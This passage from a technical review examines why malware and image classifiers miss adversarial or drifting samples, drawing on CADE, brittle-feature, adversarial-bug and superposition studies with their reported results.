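where *x*′ is the altered sample, *E* is the encoder, *R* is a penalty that grows with the number of copied features, and λ is its weight. The copied features are the explanation, because replacing them moves the sample towards the known class.

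Yang and colleagues compared this with random features and with a search for features that would move the sample across CADE's detection boundary. They report the average distance to the nearest class mean for FakeDoc, an Android malware family, and for Infiltration, a type of network attack. All the methods changed the same number of features, on average about 45 of 1,340 for FakeDoc and 16 of 83 for Infiltration.

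| | FakeDoc | Infiltration |
|---|---|---|
| Original distance | 5.363 | 11.715 |
| Random features | 5.422 | 11.546 |
| Boundary-based method | 3.960 | 6.184 |
| CADE | 0.065 | 2.349 |
| Samples that CADE's changes moved across the detection boundary | 97.64% | 1.41% |

CADE's changes reduced the distance by 98.8% for FakeDoc and 79.9% for Infiltration, yet almost none of the Infiltration samples crossed the boundary. A large change in position can therefore leave a decision unchanged, even when the decision depends only on distance. The boundary separates familiar samples from drifting ones, so crossing it does not show that the original malware classifier would change its label. The experiment tests an explanation of where a sample sits, but not of why the classifier missed it.

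The boundary-based method did poorly because drifting samples can lie so far from the boundary that small sets of changes never cross it. The method then cannot identify which features matter. An evasive sample deep inside an empty region would pose the same problem. Measuring changes in distance would avoid this problem in both cases.

The comparison with random features is less demanding than it looks. Copying every feature on which *x* and *r* differ would turn one sample into the other, so a short distance is impressive only if CADE copies a small share of those features. Suppose the two samples differ in 60 of the 1,340 features. If 45 features were chosen at random from the whole list, only about two would be ones that differ, and copying them would barely change the sample. A fairer control would choose only from the features that differ.

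The selected features make sense for FakeDoc. In one example, many of them concerned reading, writing and sending text messages, which fits outside reports that this malware uses texts to sign victims up for paid services.

Another of Yang and colleagues' examples is Tinba, a Windows program that attacks banking websites. Analysts at the security company Blue Hexagon had noticed that it often evaded machine-learning detectors. CADE picked out 45 features that distinguished the new Tinba samples from the nearest known family, including a setting that allows a program to use more memory. Compilers for 64-bit programs enable this setting by default, whereas most Windows malware is 32-bit, and Yang and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why Tinba evades detectors. To test that, they would need to switch the setting in Tinba samples and see whether the detectors then caught them. Until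 someone does this, we know only that the setting helps distinguish Tinba from its nearest family.

Yang and colleagues also changed the training data instead of the samples. A detector trained on older Android apps had an F1 of 0.70 on newer ones. They used CADE to select 100 unfamiliar apps from a separate part of the newer collection, added them to the training data with correct labels and retrained the detector. Its F1 rose to 0.91, compared with 0.71 when an earlier method, Transcend, chose the 100 apps. This experiment links latent distance to errors more directly than a plot could. Adding 100 randomly chosen apps would show how much of the gain depended on distance.

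If an evasive sample was made from a real one, a researcher could restore the suspected features to their original values and check whether the sample returns to its original position and label. A generated sample has no original, so the replacement values would have to come from a real malicious sample that the classifier catches. Either replacement can produce a combination of features that no working program has, in which case researchers may learn little about real attacks from the classifier's response.

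### Brittle but predictive features

The same position in latent space is compatible with several explanations. The off-manifold hypothesis attributes adversarial examples to a lack of training data around them, whereas Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute them to patterns in the training data.

A feature here is a function *f* that turns an input *x* into a number. With the label *y* coded as +1 or −1, the feature is useful if the average of *y*·*f*(*x*) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every input. A useful feature that fails this condition is brittle. For example, a faint texture might have an average of 0.5, but if an attacker can lower *y*·*f*(*x*) by 2 for every image, the average becomes −1.5. Ordinary training rewards any useful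 feature, including brittle ones.

To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered CIFAR-10 training images until a network assigned each one to a chosen wrong class, then labeled it with that class, which looks wrong to a person. They trained new networks on these images and tested them on ordinary images with correct labels. Accuracy was 63.3% when they chose the wrong classes at random and 43.7% when they gave all images from the same class the same wrong label, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing.

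The 43.7% result is more striking because, with fixed wrong classes, the visible features consistently point to the wrong answer. A network that relied on them would do worse than chance, so the brittle features must have supplied the useful information. Crawford and colleagues repeated both experiments and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered unrelated images until their penultimate-layer features matched those of real training images, then gave them those images' labels. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, a network trained on the altered images was 81.5% accurate on real test images, compared with 94.1% for normal training. The altered images looked mislabelled, but their latent positions contained real information about the assigned classes.

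A missed sample may therefore lie among benign data because it has features that really predict the benign class. A blind-spot explanation would then be wrong, even if the plot looked the same. Ilyas and colleagues also tested a consequence of their account by training five network designs on the relabelled images. The designs that learned more from these images were more vulnerable to adversarial examples made for the original network.

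*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical essay, concludes from such results that these features are more than noise in one training set. It also describes an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer would give an adversarial image, and did better than chance for most of the images. Some of the features may therefore be partly visible to people.

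### Weaknesses of one trained network

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial examples can have other causes. Crawford and colleagues use the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that exploit irregularities in one trained network instead of predictive features. To identify these bugs, they train four more networks of the same design from different random starts. They measure how much the four networks' average prediction changes between the original and altered image, then divide this by the typical difference between unaltered images of the two classes. A score near 0 suggests a bug, because the other networks' predictions hardly change, while a score near 1 suggests that the attack changed features that all the networks use.

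For a standard CIFAR-10 network, 64.3% of successful adversarial examples scored below 0.10 when the attack could change each pixel by 1/255. The share fell to 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. In an adversarially trained network, the share was still 36.6% at 8/255 and fell to 3.5% at 32/255. Small attacks therefore relied on bugs much more than large ones.

Crawford and colleagues tested the distinction by making examples designed not to affect the other networks. After small random crops, rotations and similar changes, only 3.9% of these examples kept the attacker's chosen label, compared with 95.1% of ordinary adversarial examples. Networks trained on relabelled examples of this kind were at most 11.3% accurate on real images, close to guessing.

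In the attacked network's penultimate layer, both kinds of example lie on the wrong side of the boundary. Comparing their positions in a network trained from another random start would help to tell them apart. Crawford and colleagues caution that the two kinds probably form a continuum, and that their measure may fail when training runs produce very different networks.

### Superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that networks are vulnerable because they store more features than their layers have dimensions. The features' directions then have to overlap, so activating one feature slightly activates others. This interference stays small in ordinary data because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. For example, fifty features, each with a strength of 0.2 and an overlap of 0.1 with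 a target feature, add 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1 to the target's apparent strength.

Gorton and Lewis tested the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then rebuild them. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and vulnerability generally rose with it, though it dipped when features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition. The experiments support a causal link in both directions for these networks.

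Gorton and Lewis could test only whether adversarial training reduces superposition in ResNet-18, an image classifier, and their test was indirect. They used sparse autoencoders, which describe a layer's output as a combination of a few active features. The autoencoders reconstructed layer outputs more accurately in adversarially trained networks, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. They had no way to change superposition directly in a real network, so its contribution to adversarial examples in such networks remains unknown.

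The number of active features might help identify adversarial images that a distance plot doesn't separate from unaltered ones. At the last layer examined, unaltered images activated 126 features on average and images from projected gradient descent activated 351. Images from the fast gradient sign method activated only 128, so the count wouldn't distinguish them from unaltered images. An autoencoder may also need more features for any unfamiliar input, adversarial or not, and a comparison with random noise of equal size would test this.

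Superposition and brittle features are hard to tell apart as explanations because Gorton and Lewis can also account for the relabelling experiments. In their view, an attack produces interfering combinations of circuits the network really uses, so a new network can learn something useful from the altered images.

### Samples that no longer belong to their class

A sample's latent-space position is also a poor explanation of a miss if the classifier was right to call the sample benign. A generated "malicious" sample may be harmless, and altering a real malicious program may stop it from working. Yang and colleagues point out that an adversarial malware sample must still run and keep its malicious behaviour. A sample that does not may belong among the benign data.

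A few invalid samples can distort the results. Suppose a generator produces 1,000 supposedly malicious samples, of which 100 are harmless. The classifier labels 150 benign, including all 100 harmless ones. The apparent miss rate is 15%, but the classifier has missed only 50 of 900 malicious samples, or 5.6%. The 100 harmless samples would probably lie closest to the benign training data, so the apparent misses that best fit the latent-space explanation would be the least likely to be real.

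Resolving this requires finding out what the sample does or depicts, which more distance measurements cannot show. For malware, a researcher can run the program and observe its behaviour. For images, people can label the samples without seeing the intended class, as they did for the generated digits in the study by Song and colleagues.

Interventions need the same check. If a researcher removes the text-message functions from a FakeDoc app and the classifier then labels it benign, the change may show which features led to the original label, but it may also have removed the behaviour that made the app malicious, in which case the new label is correct.
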